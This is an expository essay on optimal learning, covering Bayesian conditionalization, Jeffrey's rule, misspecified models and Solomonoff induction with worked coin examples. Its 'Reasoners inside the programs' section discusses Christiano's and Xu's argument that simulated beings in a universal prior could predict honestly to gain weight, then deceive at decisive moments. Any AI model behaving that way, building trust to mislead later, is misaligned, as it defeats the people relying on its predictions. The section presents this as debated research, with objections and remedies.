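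Peter M. Brown (1976) gives an argument for conditionalizing that doesn't involve a bookmaker. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, describe it as the less familiar of the two practical arguments. Suppose the learner will face some decision after the toss and will choose whatever then seems best to her. By her present probabilities, conditionalizing leads to choices that are at least as good on average as those from any other plan, and strictly better for some decisions. So a learner who cares only about her goals also has a reason to conditionalize on the evidence she gets, though the argument doesn't settle whether that evidence was worth getting.

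### Arguments from accuracy

Other philosophers leave out bets and decisions and ask only how close a learner's probabilities will be to the truth. The Brier score measures the inaccuracy of a probability by squaring its distance from 1 if the hypothesis is true, or from 0 if it is false. By the learner's own prior, eight fifteenths (about 53%) of the probability of heads comes from the 0.8 hypothesis. If she plans to give that hypothesis 53% after heads, she should expect a penalty of 0.249 on it when heads comes up, compared with 0.267 if she plans to give it 40%.

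Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only plan that maximizes expected accuracy. One condition is that the accuracy measure is strictly proper, meaning that a person with coherent probabilities always expects her own to score better than any others. The Brier score and the logarithmic loss are both strictly proper.

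The result concerns the plan a learner should make before the toss. Once she has seen heads, her old probabilities are out of date, and Pettigrew and Briggs note that it isn't obvious why she should still consult them. In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), Pettigrew returns to this problem and defends an argument that he and Hannes Leitgeb had proposed and that he had since given up. On this approach, she discards the cases in which the toss was tails, keeps her old weights for the rest, and picks the probabilities with the best weighted accuracy, which are the ones Bayes' rule gives. A critic could still ask why the old weights should count, though they no longer include possibilities she knows to be false.

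Pettigrew and Briggs object to expected accuracy for a different reason. A plan with poor expected accuracy may be foolish, like buying a lottery ticket, but it isn't inconsistent, and it might turn out well. They therefore look for a failing that doesn't depend on how things turn out. They score a prior and a plan together by adding the inaccuracy before the evidence to the inaccuracy after it. They argue that any pair that violates conditionalization is less accurate in every possible case than some pair that obeys it.

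Take the learner who plans to stop at 40%. Before the toss, she gives 26.7% to heads from a 0.8 coin, 23.3% to heads from one of the others, and 50% to tails. A second learner gives the same three possibilities 22%, 27.5% and 50.5% and conditionalizes, so after heads he gives the 0.8 hypothesis 44.4%. The table shows their total Brier penalties on the three possibilities.

| What happens | Her penalty | His penalty |
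|---|---|---|
| Heads, and the chance is 0.8 | 1.562 | 1.556 |
| Heads, and the chance is 0.5 or 0.2 | 1.229 | 1.224 |
| Tails | 0.376 | 0.369 |

He does slightly better whatever happens, which means her prior and her plan don't fit together. She could fix this by changing either one, so it doesn't follow that she should adopt his prior.

Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, shows that one part of the theorem is false. Suppose the learner gives probability zero to the coin landing on its edge, and plans to become certain of heads if that happens. Her plan still meets the formal definition of conditionalization, which doesn't restrict how she responds to events with a prior of zero. But a more sensible plan would be more accurate if the coin landed on its edge and equally accurate otherwise. Nielsen proves corrected theorems that restore the argument.

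None of these arguments determines which hypotheses or priors the learner should start with. She could pass all these tests with a prior of 99.9% for the 0.2 hypothesis, or without ever having thought of the 0.8 hypothesis. Pettigrew remarks that subjective Bayesians allow a wide range of initial opinions but hardly any freedom once evidence arrives.

### Evidence that is less than certain

The arguments also depend on assumptions about evidence that don't always hold for real learners. One is that the things a learner might find out are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, as heads and tails do. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that Greaves and Wallace's result requires this, and also requires the learner to be sure that whatever she learns is true.

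Suppose a friend watches the first toss and phones the learner if and only if it lands heads. If no call comes, the toss landed tails, and the probability of the 0.8 hypothesis should fall from 33% to 13%. Treating the silence as no evidence would leave it at 33%. Schoenfield proves that, in general, agents maximize expected accuracy by conditionalizing on the fact that they learned something, rather than on the thing itself. Here the learner should update on having received no call. Most Bayesians could accept this correction, since it amounts to describing the evidence more fully.

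The assumption that a learner is never wrong about what she becomes certain of is also easy to doubt. Michael Rescorla pointed out that the standard arguments rely on this assumption, and offered a Dutch book argument that does not. Pettigrew (2020) extended the accuracy-dominance argument so that it does not rely on the assumption either.

Richard Jeffrey's deeper objection was that learning from experience doesn't have to make anything certain. In his best-known example, a piece of cloth seen by candlelight may look green, but the observer isn't sure that it is. Jeffrey showed how to readjust probabilities on evidence that is itself only probable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* explains.

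His rule is called probability kinematics, or Jeffrey conditionalization. Suppose the learner glimpses the first toss in poor light, and the glimpse leaves her 90% sure of heads. She works out what she would believe after each result and averages the answers:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=0.9\,P_{\text{old}}(H\mid\text{heads})+0.1\,P_{\text{old}}(H\mid\text{tails})$$

For the 0.8 hypothesis this gives 0.9 × 0.533 + 0.1 × 0.133, or about 49%. If she had been certain of heads, the rule would have given 53%, the same as ordinary updating. The rule requires rigidity, which means that the glimpse may change her opinion about how the coin landed but not what she would conclude about its bias from heads or tails.

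The usual Bayesian reply is that she did learn for certain how the toss looked. If that appearance is nine times as probable after heads as after tails, ordinary updating takes her from 50% to 90% for heads and to the same 49% for the 0.8 hypothesis. This also avoids an oddity in Jeffrey's rule. If one look leaves her 90% sure of heads and another leaves her 60% sure, the rule leaves her with whichever figure came last. If she instead treats the looks as separate pieces of evidence, with strengths of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, she ends at 93% in either order.

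Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that, when there are finitely many possibilities, a theorist can represent any change of opinion as conditionalization on some extra proposition, provided the change doesn't raise any probability from zero. But the extra proposition may exist only in the theorist's representation. For example, a person who glimpses a coin has rarely formed an opinion beforehand about every way it might look.

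In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) derive Bayesianism from the requirement to minimize inaccuracy. They object to Jeffrey's rule because they find that it conflicts with this requirement unless rigidity is assumed from the start.

Jeffrey eventually called his wider position radical probabilism. It requires neither certainty nor rigidity, and a learner's probabilities may change in almost any way as long as they stay coherent over time. Coherence requires, for example, that her present probability equal the average of those she expects to have later, which is close to the condition that protected the undecided learner from the bookmaker. A radical probabilist therefore has no formula for the best response to each piece of evidence, which makes it much harder to say what optimal learning would be.

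The Bayesian reply seems strong for agents like the courier. They receive one observation at a time from a known set, so they have a definite input to update on even when that input is a poor guide to the world. Jeffrey's objection has more force against a theory of people, or of any agent that can't be sure what its own inputs were.

### When the true chance is not on the list

A learning problem is realizable if the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is actually 0.65, and the learner's nearest hypotheses are 0.5 and 0.8. She can never discover the true chance, because 0.65 is not one of her hypotheses. In the long run she will become almost certain that the coin is fair, even though 0.65 is equally far from 0.5 and 0.8.

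The reason lies in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra logarithmic loss per toss from predicting with a chance *q* when the true chance is *p*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With *p* = 0.65, the divergence is 0.046 for the 0.5 hypothesis, 0.061 for 0.8 and 0.477 for 0.2. Although 0.65 is equally far from 0.5 and 0.8, the log odds of the fair coin over the 0.8 hypothesis therefore rise by about 0.015 per toss on average. Bayes' rule favours the fair coin over the 0.8 hypothesis whenever fewer than 66.1% of the tosses are heads, and 65% is just below that threshold.

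The learner approaches certainty slowly and can be misled along the way. After a thousand tosses, there is still nearly a one-in-four chance that more than 66.1% have been heads. With 670 heads, she would give odds of roughly 280,000 to one in favor of 0.8 over the fair coin, and would later have to reverse herself. Her confidence at any moment is therefore a poor guide to whether she has found even the best hypothesis on her list.

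Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, analysed the general case. Under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, but it need not settle if that set contains more than one. For example, if the coin's true chance of heads were exactly at the 66.1% line, neither neighbouring hypothesis would have an advantage, and the learner would keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to much larger families of hypotheses and showed that the posterior concentrates near those with the smallest divergence from the truth.

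The learner's total loss is still guaranteed to be within 1.1 of that of the best hypothesis on her list, but that hypothesis now loses 0.046 on every toss, so its total loss grows without limit. Someone who gave the 0.5 and 0.8 hypotheses equal weight and never updated would predict heads with a chance of 65% every time, which is exactly right. In this case, an agent that learns by Bayes' rule does worse than one that doesn't learn at all. The guarantee allows this because it compares the learner with each hypothesis on its own, not with the best fixed blend of them.

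If an agent's actions affect what evidence it receives, its estimates may also keep changing. Suppose a shopkeeper wrongly assumes that her sales fall in a straight line as her price rises. One line may fit best when her price is high, and another when it is low. Each time she revises her estimate, she may change her price and so make a different line fit better. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners of this kind, whose actions sometimes never converge.

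### What the world model already contains

Bayesian updating, which Altair would leave out of the ideal, formalises optimal learning, but only relative to a prior and a list of hypotheses. Given both, no other rule offers a better guarantee for every hypothesis at once. A learner who plans to use another rule expects to form less accurate beliefs and make no better decisions.

A full world model, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, already contains every update. In the coin example, the 76% chance of heads is the probability of the ten results followed by another head, divided by the probability of the ten results. So a theory that gives an agent such a model, and has the agent predict from it consistently, also gives it Bayesian learning, even if the theory never mentions learning.

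A full specification of the model doesn't explain why it has this prior and these hypotheses. The choice of three hypotheses is arbitrary, and the coin with a chance of 0.65 shows how much loss it can cause. A longer list remedies this with little added loss. With 99 hypotheses, from 0.01 to 0.99, and equal priors, the limit on the total extra loss rises only from 1.1 to 4.6, and a learner who has settled on the wrong coin loses about 4.6 in every hundred tosses. Because the limit grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, one might want to include every hypothesis that a computer program could express.

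## Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its total error on any of these patterns stays within a fixed limit, however long the sequence runs. But no computer can run the predictor exactly, and critics doubt that it is as universal as its supporters claim.

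### Programs written by coin flips

The task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. Text, pictures and weather records can all be encoded this way, so the task covers many kinds of prediction.

Solomonoff's method, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, uses a monotone Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) describe a machine with a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and a work tape for its calculations. The input and output tapes move in only one direction, so the machine can't take back a bit it has printed. The machine must also be universal, which means it can imitate any other monotone machine if the input tape starts with a string of bits specific to that machine. The string works like an interpreter that lets a computer run programs in another language.

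Now imagine filling the input tape by tossing a fair coin. Most of the results will be nonsense, but any particular program of ℓ bits will appear at the start of the tape with probability 2^−ℓ. A 10-bit program turns up about once in a thousand attempts and a 20-bit program about once in a million. The universal prior *M*(*x*) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the sequence *x*:

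$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers every program *p* that makes the universal machine *U* print output that begins with *x*. To avoid counting a tape twice, *p* includes only the bits *U* has read when it prints the last bit of *x*. The probability that the next bit is *b* is *M*(*xb*)/*M*(*x*).

For simplicity, suppose that only two programs print sequences beginning 0101. One has 5 bits and repeats 01 forever, and the other has 8 bits and prints 0101 and then only 1s. Then *M*(0101) is 1/32 + 1/256 and *M*(01010) is 1/32, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9. If a 0 follows, the 8-bit program loses all its weight. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which programs that have printed a wrong bit are eliminated and the rest keep their relative weights.

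A string's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 1s has a very low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain them. Hutter (2009) notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that short programs contribute most of the sum, so *M*(*x*) is roughly 2^−*K*(*x*).

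Programs can also express hypotheses about chance by using later bits of the input tape as a source of randomness. For example, a short program could tell the machine to read two bits at a time and print 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise. Its output would look like the tosses of a coin that lands heads three times in four, with 1 standing for heads.

### The same predictor as a mixture

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another, so *M*(*x*0) and *M*(*x*1) can add up to less than *M*(*x*). A function that may lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. *M* is also lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that rise towards *M*(*x*) but can't compute how far each estimate is from it. The program runs all possible inputs in parallel and adds 2^−ℓ to its estimate each time an input of length ℓ produces *x*.

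Up to a constant factor, *M* equals a Bayesian mixture of all lower-semicomputable semimeasures ν, each with prior weight 2^−*K*(ν), where *K*(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. So choosing programs at random is equivalent to listing hypotheses and giving simpler ones more weight.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why Levin's version includes hypotheses whose probabilities can sum to less than one. No program can list all and only the computable hypotheses whose probabilities sum to one, because it would have to determine in advance which machines keep printing forever. But a program can list all the monotone machines, including those that get stuck, and these correspond exactly to the lower-semicomputable semimeasures.

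### How many mistakes it can make

Suppose a 1,000-bit program, about as long as 125 characters of plain text, prints the sequence that the learner is watching. The coin tosses produce this program with probability 2^−1000, so *M*(*x*) never falls below 2^−1000, however long *x* becomes. *M*(*x*) is 1 before any bits appear, and it falls by at least half each time *M* gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most 1,000 times, so someone who always bets on the likelier bit loses at most 1,000 bets, even if the sequence goes on for a trillion bits. By the same reasoning, *M* gives the true bit less than 90% at most about 6,600 times, and less than 99% at most about 69,000 times.

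Solomonoff proved a more general theorem in 1978. Let μ be the true distribution of the sequence, which may involve chance, and let *K*(μ) be the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the theorem in this form:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(0\,|\,x_{<t})-\mu(0\,|\,x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

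Here *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the bits before time *t*, and the left side is the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of a 0. Depending on the exact version of *M*, the right side may need an added fixed constant.

The proof starts from the same inequality as the loss limit for the three coins. *M*(*x*) is at least 2^−*K*(μ) times μ(*x*), so

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)}\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

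The logarithm for the whole sequence is the sum of the logarithms for its bits. When we average over the sequences that μ might produce, each bit's logarithm becomes an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from the previous section, so the expected divergences add up to at most *K*(μ) ln 2. With two outcomes, the divergence is always at least twice the squared gap in probability. For instance, predicting 0.5 when the true chance is 0.65 gives a divergence of 0.046, and twice the squared gap is 0.045. The expected squared gaps therefore add up to at most half of *K*(μ) ln 2, which is the theorem.

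If a 100-bit program describes μ, the expected total of the squared gaps is at most about 35. The expected squared gap can therefore be 0.01 or more (a typical gap of at least 0.1) at fewer than 3,500 points in the sequence. Because the expected total is finite, the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends these results from bits to any finite set of symbols.

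### In what sense this is optimal

No predictor can guarantee much better predictions for every sequence. For any predictor, computable or not, we can build a sequence by choosing the bit it rates less likely at each of the first 1,000 steps, then adding only 0s. A program that stores the first 1,000 bits can print this sequence, so its complexity is at most 1,000 bits plus a small overhead, and the predictor gave each of those bits a probability of one half or less.

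Solomonoff's theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data. In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish objected to assumptions of this type because nature, as far as he knew, doesn't share statisticians' computational limits. But the limit on a mixture's extra logarithmic loss requires no assumption about nature. *M*'s loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most ln 2 times the length of that predictor's description in bits. So if a 500-bit weather model predicts well, *M* will do nearly as well over the long run, whether or not the weather is computable.

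These guarantees limit the number of mistakes but don't determine when they happen. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reports that, when a program generates the sequence, the probability of a wrong bit at time *t* is below 1/*t* at all but a vanishing fraction of times. The exceptions tend to be times that are easy to describe. Suppose a learner has seen only 0s. One program prints 0s forever, and another prints 0s until the millionth bit, which is a 1. If specifying "a million" takes only 12 extra bits, the learner gives the wrong prediction a probability of roughly one in 4,000 at the millionth bit. An ordinary seven-digit number might take 20 bits or more, which makes the probability one in a million or less. Hutter points out that *M* therefore predicts poorly now and then, although its total error is small.

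*M* also never identifies the true program. If two programs print the digits of π using different formulas, no amount of data will change their relative weights. Sunehag and Hutter distinguish prediction, for which Solomonoff induction uses a mixture, from choosing a single explanatory hypothesis. This matters for Altair's interest in structure because an agent with *M* has excellent forecasts but may not have a single world model to plan with.

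Convergence with probability 1 also allows exceptions. Some sequences pass every computable test of randomness for the true distribution, yet the predictions of at least some versions of *M* fail to converge on them. Hutter describes this result as unexpected, but it has little practical importance because the exceptional sequences have a combined probability of zero.

### A coin with any chance of heads

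Solomonoff's theorem doesn't cover every coin, because there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than programs. For most possible coins, no program can calculate the exact chance of heads, so *K*(μ) is infinite. But *M* can still learn to predict these coins, because it includes programs that treat the chance as unknown.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove this for a wide range of models with continuous parameters. Their paper, from September 2026, connects *M* with singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings make the same predictions. A Bayesian with such a model puts a prior on the parameters and averages the probabilities that the different settings give to the data. The average after *n* observations is the evidence, *Zₙ*. Watanabe showed that, under certain conditions,

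$$-\ln Z_n = nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O(1)$$

The term *nLₙ*(*w*₀) is the total loss of the best parameter setting, and the last term stays bounded in probability as *n* grows. The learning coefficient λ and its multiplicity *m* depend on the shape of the set of best parameters. In a regular model, in which different settings make different predictions, λ is half the number of parameters. A coin with an unknown chance of heads has one parameter, so λ is ½, and not knowing the chance adds about 6.9 to the total loss over a million tosses, give or take a bounded amount.

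A singular model can have a smaller complexity penalty than its number of parameters suggests. Suppose a model sets the chance of heads to 0.5 + *ab*, where *a* and *b* both lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the coin is fair. Every pair in which *a* or *b* is zero then gives the correct probability, and λ is ½ instead of the 1 that two parameters would normally give.

To carry this formula over to *M*, Troiani and Murfet needed one program that works for every *n*, because a separate program for each *n* would have to grow longer as the data did. Their program uses random bits from the input tape to choose a small region of possible parameters. It prints an observation drawn from the model at the centre of the region, then narrows the region and repeats. At step *t* the region is small enough that replacing any parameter in it with the centre changes the logarithm of the probability by at most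 1/*t*². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, so the probability that the program prints any given data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the evidence, however much data there is.

Since this program is one of those in *M*, it follows that

$$-\ln M(X^n)\;\le\; nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O(1)$$

The length of the model's description affects only the constant term. Learning the model therefore adds a fixed amount to the total prediction loss, while the loss from learning its parameters grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

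The result gives only an upper limit on the loss. Another program might predict the same data far better, so it doesn't follow that *M* measures simplicity by the learning coefficient. The proof also requires the model to give every outcome at least some fixed positive probability, and the formula with λ requires independent observations.

### Why no computer can run it

Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, when he proved that no computable method of induction can eventually detect every computable pattern. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal logic of induction. Putnam argued that an ideal method should detect all these patterns and should itself be computable, or it wouldn't count as a method.

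Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs it and always prints the bit to which it assigns a lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. If *M* were computable, this construction would yield a program of some length, say 5,000 bits, whose sequence *M* would mispredict forever. The limit on mistakes for that sequence is 5,000, so *M* can't be computable.

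Because *M*(*x*) is lower semicomputable, a computer can approach it from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such values. As the estimates of both rise, the estimated ratio can move up or down, so a computer that has given 70% for hours may still have to change its answer to 20%. The estimates converge, but no program can tell in general when they are close. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the predictions are not even lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg argues that this is a practical problem, because a forecaster must stop calculating at some point and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, nobody has explained how the forecaster is supposed to make it.

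Solomonoff replied that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard", which practical methods approach as they use more computing power. An ideal doesn't have to be attainable, and many philosophers describe ideal reasoners that no person could become. This is a fair defence of *M* as a definition. But an approximation falls short of *M* in every finite case, and it takes a separate argument to show that closer approximations are better.

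### Choosing the machine

All the probabilities above depend on which universal machine reads the tape. If one machine can simulate another with a 50-bit prefix, complexities measured on the first exceed those measured on the second by at most 50 bits. This is the invariance theorem, the usual reason for treating Kolmogorov complexity as objective. But the prefix can be any length, and even a small difference in complexity can completely change a prediction.

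Suppose that on machine *U* the probability of twenty 0s in a row is 1/32, and that after seeing them *M* gives another 0 a chance of 99%. Another machine, *V*, starts by reading the first bit on its input tape. If that bit is 1, *V* prints twenty 0s and then only 1s. If it is 0, *V* runs the rest of the tape as *U* would. *V* is also universal, since it can run any program for *U* with one extra bit. But when *M* is defined using *V*, it gives a 1 a chance of 97% after twenty 0s, because the one-bit program has a weight of 1/2 and everything else that fits the data has a combined weight of 1/64.

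If the next bit is a 0, that rules out the trap, and the two machines agree exactly from then on. Supporters point out that, more generally, when a computable process generates the data, predictors based on any two universal machines converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. But this guarantee only holds in the limit of unlimited data, and after twenty bits the choice of machine can still determine the prediction.

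The trap resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which Hutter lists among the field's open problems. In Hutter's version, "grue" things are green until 2020 and blue afterwards. In a language with a basic word for grue, "all emeralds are grue" is a shorter hypothesis than "all emeralds are green". A mathematical definition of a natural machine, one without such words built in, would help. In 2009 Hutter called finding one the most important open problem in universal induction and probably the hardest. Sterkenburg reports that the choice of machine is still widely seen as one of the theory's main challenges.

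Sunehag and Hutter derive Solomonoff induction from a choice of machine and four demands on an agent's behaviour. The agent must predict by choosing programs, make consistent decisions, be indifferent at first between programs of equal length, and not change its mind when an observation agrees with its choice. The probabilities that indifference gives depend on how one describes the alternatives. Their example is a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates vegetables from fruit gives the carrot a probability of one half, while a code with one symbol for each item gives it one third.

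### Neth's dilemma

Supporters of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that *M* is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and they answer objections about the choice of machine by saying that the differences disappear as data accumulate. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these replies are in tension, because computable approximations based on different machines need not converge.

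Two computable approximations to Solomonoff induction can disagree forever, no matter how much data they receive. Putnam's construction takes any computable approximation and builds a sequence in which the approximation gives each new bit a probability of 50% or less. This sequence is computable, so a second approximation, based on a machine with a short program for it, can give each new bit a probability of nearly 100%. Allowing the first approximation more computing time at every step doesn't help as long as a program sets the schedule, because the procedure is still computable and the construction still applies.

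A supporter can avoid this dilemma by giving up one of the replies. She could keep the exact *M* as an ideal and accept that no real learner shares its convergence. Or she could recommend a particular approximation and defend her choice of machine on other grounds, for example that it suits the data she expects. The dilemma doesn't affect *M* as a mathematical object, but it does mean that a computable learner cannot start with an arbitrary universal machine and rely on the data to correct that choice.

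### Whether the prior is universal in more than name

Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. A predictor that is as good as every computable method is not itself computable, so it isn't one of the methods it is compared with. Levin's framework does not clearly escape this problem. Its mixture *M* belongs to the class it mixes over, the lower-semicomputable semimeasures, but the predictions derived from *M* are not lower semicomputable, as Leike and Hutter proved. There is also little apparent reason to identify the possible prediction methods with this class. If the predictor need not be computable in even this weaker sense, a mixture of all computable distributions is a simpler choice, and its probabilities sum to one.

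He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. The guarantees follow from dominance, which means that for each hypothesis in the class, *M* assigns any data at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis assigns. Any positive weights give *M* this property, whether or not they favour short programs. One can also obtain the same class of predictors by filling the input tape with some other computable random process instead of fair coin tosses, and the simple link between probability and program length then disappears.

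This criticism seems right about the proofs, though a preference for simplicity is harder to avoid than it implies. The weights on an infinite list must have a finite sum, so almost all hypotheses that take a million bits to describe get tiny weights under any prior. But the theory can't justify the further claim that a particular machine measures simplicity correctly.

Sterkenburg objects to treating Solomonoff induction as the gold standard. Every computable method counts as an approximation to *M* for some choice of machine and limits on computation, so the advice to approximate *M* excludes no computable method. In his view, the advice amounts to telling people to include as many hypotheses as they can, and they would do better to study which assumptions their method makes. He applies this argument to a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, which reported that neural networks with randomly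 chosen parameters favour functions that a standard compression program can shorten, and noted a similarity to Solomonoff induction. He finds the result interesting for what it shows about these networks' assumptions, but not as evidence that they approach a universal prior.

### Reasoners inside the programs

The traps described so far came from machines designed to contain them. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that any natural version of *M* contains far worse traps, because some short programs simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants. Mark Xu explains this argument more fully in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

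The argument depends on *M* penalising programs for their length but not for how long they run. A program of a few dozen bytes could simulate a universe for billions of years. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for reading off the output would take around 16 bytes, and allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe that produces intelligent life.

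Such beings might work out the laws of their universe and realise that what happens at certain places in it, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals, is the output of a program in *M*. If someone in another universe is using *M* to make important decisions, the beings could gain influence there. They would simulate that person's world and output correct predictions until their program had built up enough weight. Then, at a decision they cared about, they would output whatever prediction suited their aims.

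For this to work, their program has to compete with the honest one, which simulates our physics and picks out the right stream of data. Xu thinks it could, because picking out the data may take many bits. For example, the honest program may have to specify one person's keyboard among everything in the universe. The simulated beings can instead concentrate on the streams of data they think are likely to feed into important decisions. Xu guesses that they need to care about only one in a million to one in a billion universal machines, and one in a thousand decisions. Together, these guesses give their program a billionfold to trillionfold advantage, equivalent to making it 30 to 40 bits shorter.

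Solomonoff's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it limits the total error but not when the errors happen. These beings would save their deceptions for the moments that mattered most. Even one deception could be disastrous if it came when someone was deciding, for example, which program to run next.

One objection Xu discusses is that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one that just predicts correctly. He replies that nobody has to write the change of behaviour into the program, since it results from the beings' own reasoning. Another objection is that different civilisations would push in different directions and cancel out. Xu answers that weights fall so steeply with program length that a single simple universe might dominate any given decision. A third is that the beings may need too much computation to simulate other worlds. Xu treats this as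 an open question, and suggests that beings in universes with abundant computing power might find it worthwhile.

He also considers two remedies. A speed prior, which penalises long running times, would reduce the weight of slow simulations, though perhaps not of universes in which intelligent life appears quickly. Choosing the universal machine at random, using detailed historical facts that take a lot of computation to simulate, would make it harder for anyone to target.

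A reviewer of Xu's post thinks the problem extends beyond Solomonoff induction to any agent that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough about other possible universes. Such an agent has to explain why it receives these particular observations, and "someone is simulating me" can be a short explanation.

Others doubt that the argument works. In an exchange below *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, one participant objects that it requires a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. The reply is that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he used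 to, because *M* does not expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts, but he still has many reservations. A commenter on Wyeth's post expects the argument to fail when someone tries to formalise it, and adds that it may not apply to approximations that people could build.

The argument is plausible but depends on rough guesses. No one has proved that simulated reasoners would have a large share of the weight in any standard version of *M*, and the 30 to 40 bits could easily be outweighed by added program length that nobody knows how to estimate. But the argument points to a weakness in the guarantee. A limit on total error treats all mistakes alike, while an agent with goals may care about one prediction more than all the others. Optimal learning, in the sense of accurate prediction, could therefore fail to serve the agent.

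### What a good model is worth

Solomonoff's theorem helps measure how much Altair's proposal leaves out. An agent that starts with the true distribution, instead of learning it with *M*, avoids a total extra loss of at most *K*(μ) ln 2. If a 1,000-bit program describes its world and the agent will make a billion predictions, this extra loss averages less than a millionth per prediction. A theorist interested only in how well the agent predicts in the long run can ignore it. But if the agent will make only 500 predictions, the limit of 1,000 mistakes guarantees nothing, and how well the agent predicts depends almost entirely on what it knew at the start.

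A theorist can't settle the question of learning by giving the agent *M* as its model, even though *M* already contains every update, as any full Bayesian model does. Altair requires world models to be learnable from limited data and computing time, and no computable process could produce *M*. His remark that uncomputable weights seem unfair applies here too. Any agent that could exist must use a narrower prior, and by Putnam's argument, there will be computable patterns it never learns.

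## Two learners who start from different beliefs

Two agents with narrower priors than Solomonoff's may start from very different beliefs. If shared data eventually brought their predictions together, a theorist could assume a good world model without asking which prior it came from. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such predictions converge under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem gives no limit on how long agreement takes, though, and doesn't guarantee that the learners agree on the truth.

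### Three opinions about a coin

Ada, Ben and Cleo watch the same coin, which is fair, though none of them knows it. Ada and Ben each have a beta prior, Beta(*a*,*b*), which weights each possible chance of heads *q* in proportion to *q*^(*a*−1) × (1−*q*)^(*b*−1). Ada's prior, Beta(1,1), gives every value of *q* equal weight. Ben's, Beta(20,2), favours high values, and is what Ada would believe after seeing 19 heads and one tail. Ada and Ben update by adding the number of heads to *a* and the number of tails to *b*, then predict heads with probability *a*/(*a*+*b*). Cleo is certain that the chance of heads is 0.9.

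| Tosses seen | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.900 |

Ben and Cleo start with almost the same prediction, but only Ben can learn. Over the thousand tosses, his total logarithmic loss is about 7.7 higher than Ada's, and most of the difference comes early. Cleo's total is more than 500 higher than Ada's, and the gap keeps growing by about 0.5 per toss.

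### When learners come to agree

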